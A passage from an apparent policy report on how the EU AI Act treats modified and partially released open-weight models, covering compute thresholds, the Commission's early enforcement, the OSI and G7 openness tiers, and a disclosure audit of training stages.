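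For Llama 3.1, a third of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a laboratory adds an RL stage using 256 NVIDIA H100 processors for 30 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. The calculation is:

256 × 30 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 2% of the threshold, so the laboratory would not become the provider. Reaching the threshold would take about 8.8 million processor-hours, or nearly $18 million at $2 an hour. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

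If the laboratory can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if that model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. The same RL stage is far below the higher threshold but eight times the lower one. A laboratory could therefore become a provider because the original developer disclosed too little, even if its own work was small compared with the original training. At the assumed speed, Amazon's SFT of the GLM base alone took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so whether Amazon exceeded the applicable threshold could depend on whether it could estimate the base model's training compute.

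Developers of a model with systemic risk must count the computing used to generate private training data, even data they discard, as training compute. The computing used to generate a model's attempts during RL would therefore probably count, but training a separate reward model would not. For other models, only computing that contributes directly to parameter updates counts, so it is less clear whether RL attempts count.

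Training compute is a poor measure of how much some changes affect a model. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with only mild fine-tuning, which would take far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could still treat someone who did this as a provider, because the one-third rule only indicates when a change is likely to be significant. But a modifier who relied on the rule alone would assume they had no new duties.

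A developer can also avoid becoming a model's provider in the EU by clearly ruling out its distribution and use there, including in other companies' products. If another company then builds a product on the model and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. Meta's exclusion for multimodal Llama models may not meet this condition, because it still lets Europeans use products that others have built on them.

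### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request information, test models itself, order developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Open-weight developers could be among them, because the Act's open-source exemption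 doesn't excuse them from publishing those summaries. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Arab48 reports that they include Chinese companies.

There had been no decision on an open-weight model by October 2026. That month, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach or sanctioned anyone.

The Commission's power to test models could eventually help with partial releases, because it can request access throughout a model's lifecycle, including to a finished version that the public can't download. However, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's Joint Research Centre, a separate scientific body, is already testing Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. LB.ua (2026), citing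 Politico, reports that a Commission spokesman said no special access had been negotiated with the developers. The Centre can therefore test only the released checkpoints, as any other outsider can.

### The Open Source Initiative and the G7

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets stricter conditions in its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must publish the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under the AI Act's exemption, developers only have to publish a summary of their training content and don't have to release training code.

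The definition lists "checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training" only as an example of what the parameters "might include", so a developer can leave them out and still comply. A partial release can also qualify as open source. For the released weights to qualify, the developer must publish the data information and code "used to derive those parameters". A company that released a model after SFT would not need to publish the code for its later RL stage, because that stage played no part in producing them.

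The G7's digital and technology ministers approved their own framework in Paris on 29 May 2026, after a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative. TechTarget dates its publication to 2 June. In the non-binding text, the G7 (2026) ministers reject a simple division into open and closed and describe a spectrum based on five elements: use restrictions, weights, the code for running the model, training code and training data. They divide it into four tiers:

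| Tier | Licence | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Weights, all code and all training data |
| Open Source AI | Open source | The same, but with detailed information in place of data that can't be shared |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Weights and the code to run them |
| Weights Available AI | Restricted, for example to non-commercial use | Weights and the code to run them |

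The ministers don't mention checkpoints or training stages. They define weights as the parameters that training produces, so a base model and a finished one can be in the same tier. Grok-1, a raw base model, and gpt-oss, published without its base model, both count as Open Weights AI. The ministers ask anyone who calls a model "open" to state which components are available and not to imply more openness than they offer. NVIDIA would have come closer to meeting that request if its model card had mentioned the missing RL stage.

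According to RedMonk, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is more detailed and grades 17 components. TechTarget reports that none of the 40 non-closed models in RedMonk's survey reached either of the top two G7 tiers.

### What developers report about training stages

In October 2026, Islam and Zaman published an audit of the documentation for 41 releases from 17 model families. Of these releases, 27 were open-weight and 14 were open-source or reproducible. They applied 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scheme for grading what developers disclose, to pretraining only. For some of these criteria, the table shows how many releases met each one.

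| Information about pretraining | Open-weight (27) | Open-source or reproducible (14) |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 27 | 14 |
| Goal of each stage | 23 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Computing used, with the method of measurement | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and every reported test | 0 | 0 |

Developers nearly always describe the stages of pretraining but rarely give a complete account of the compute they used. Some give a partial account, as Meta did when it published a figure for Llama 3.1 without explaining how it had measured it. Outsiders can often still estimate training compute to apply the one-third rule, because it is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, and most open-weight developers report the amount of data.

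Newer releases are not consistently better documented. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The audit includes only models with a detailed report from their developer, so it probably overstates disclosure across all models. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked them against the documents.

Islam and Zaman left out SFT, preference training and RL, so their results don't show how often developers describe those stages. Extending the audit to post-training would help, but a developer can meet the criterion by describing all the stages, even if the released weights haven't been through all of them. NVIDIA's paper describes all three stages of Alpamayo-R1's training, so the model could pass even though the released weights had been through only two.
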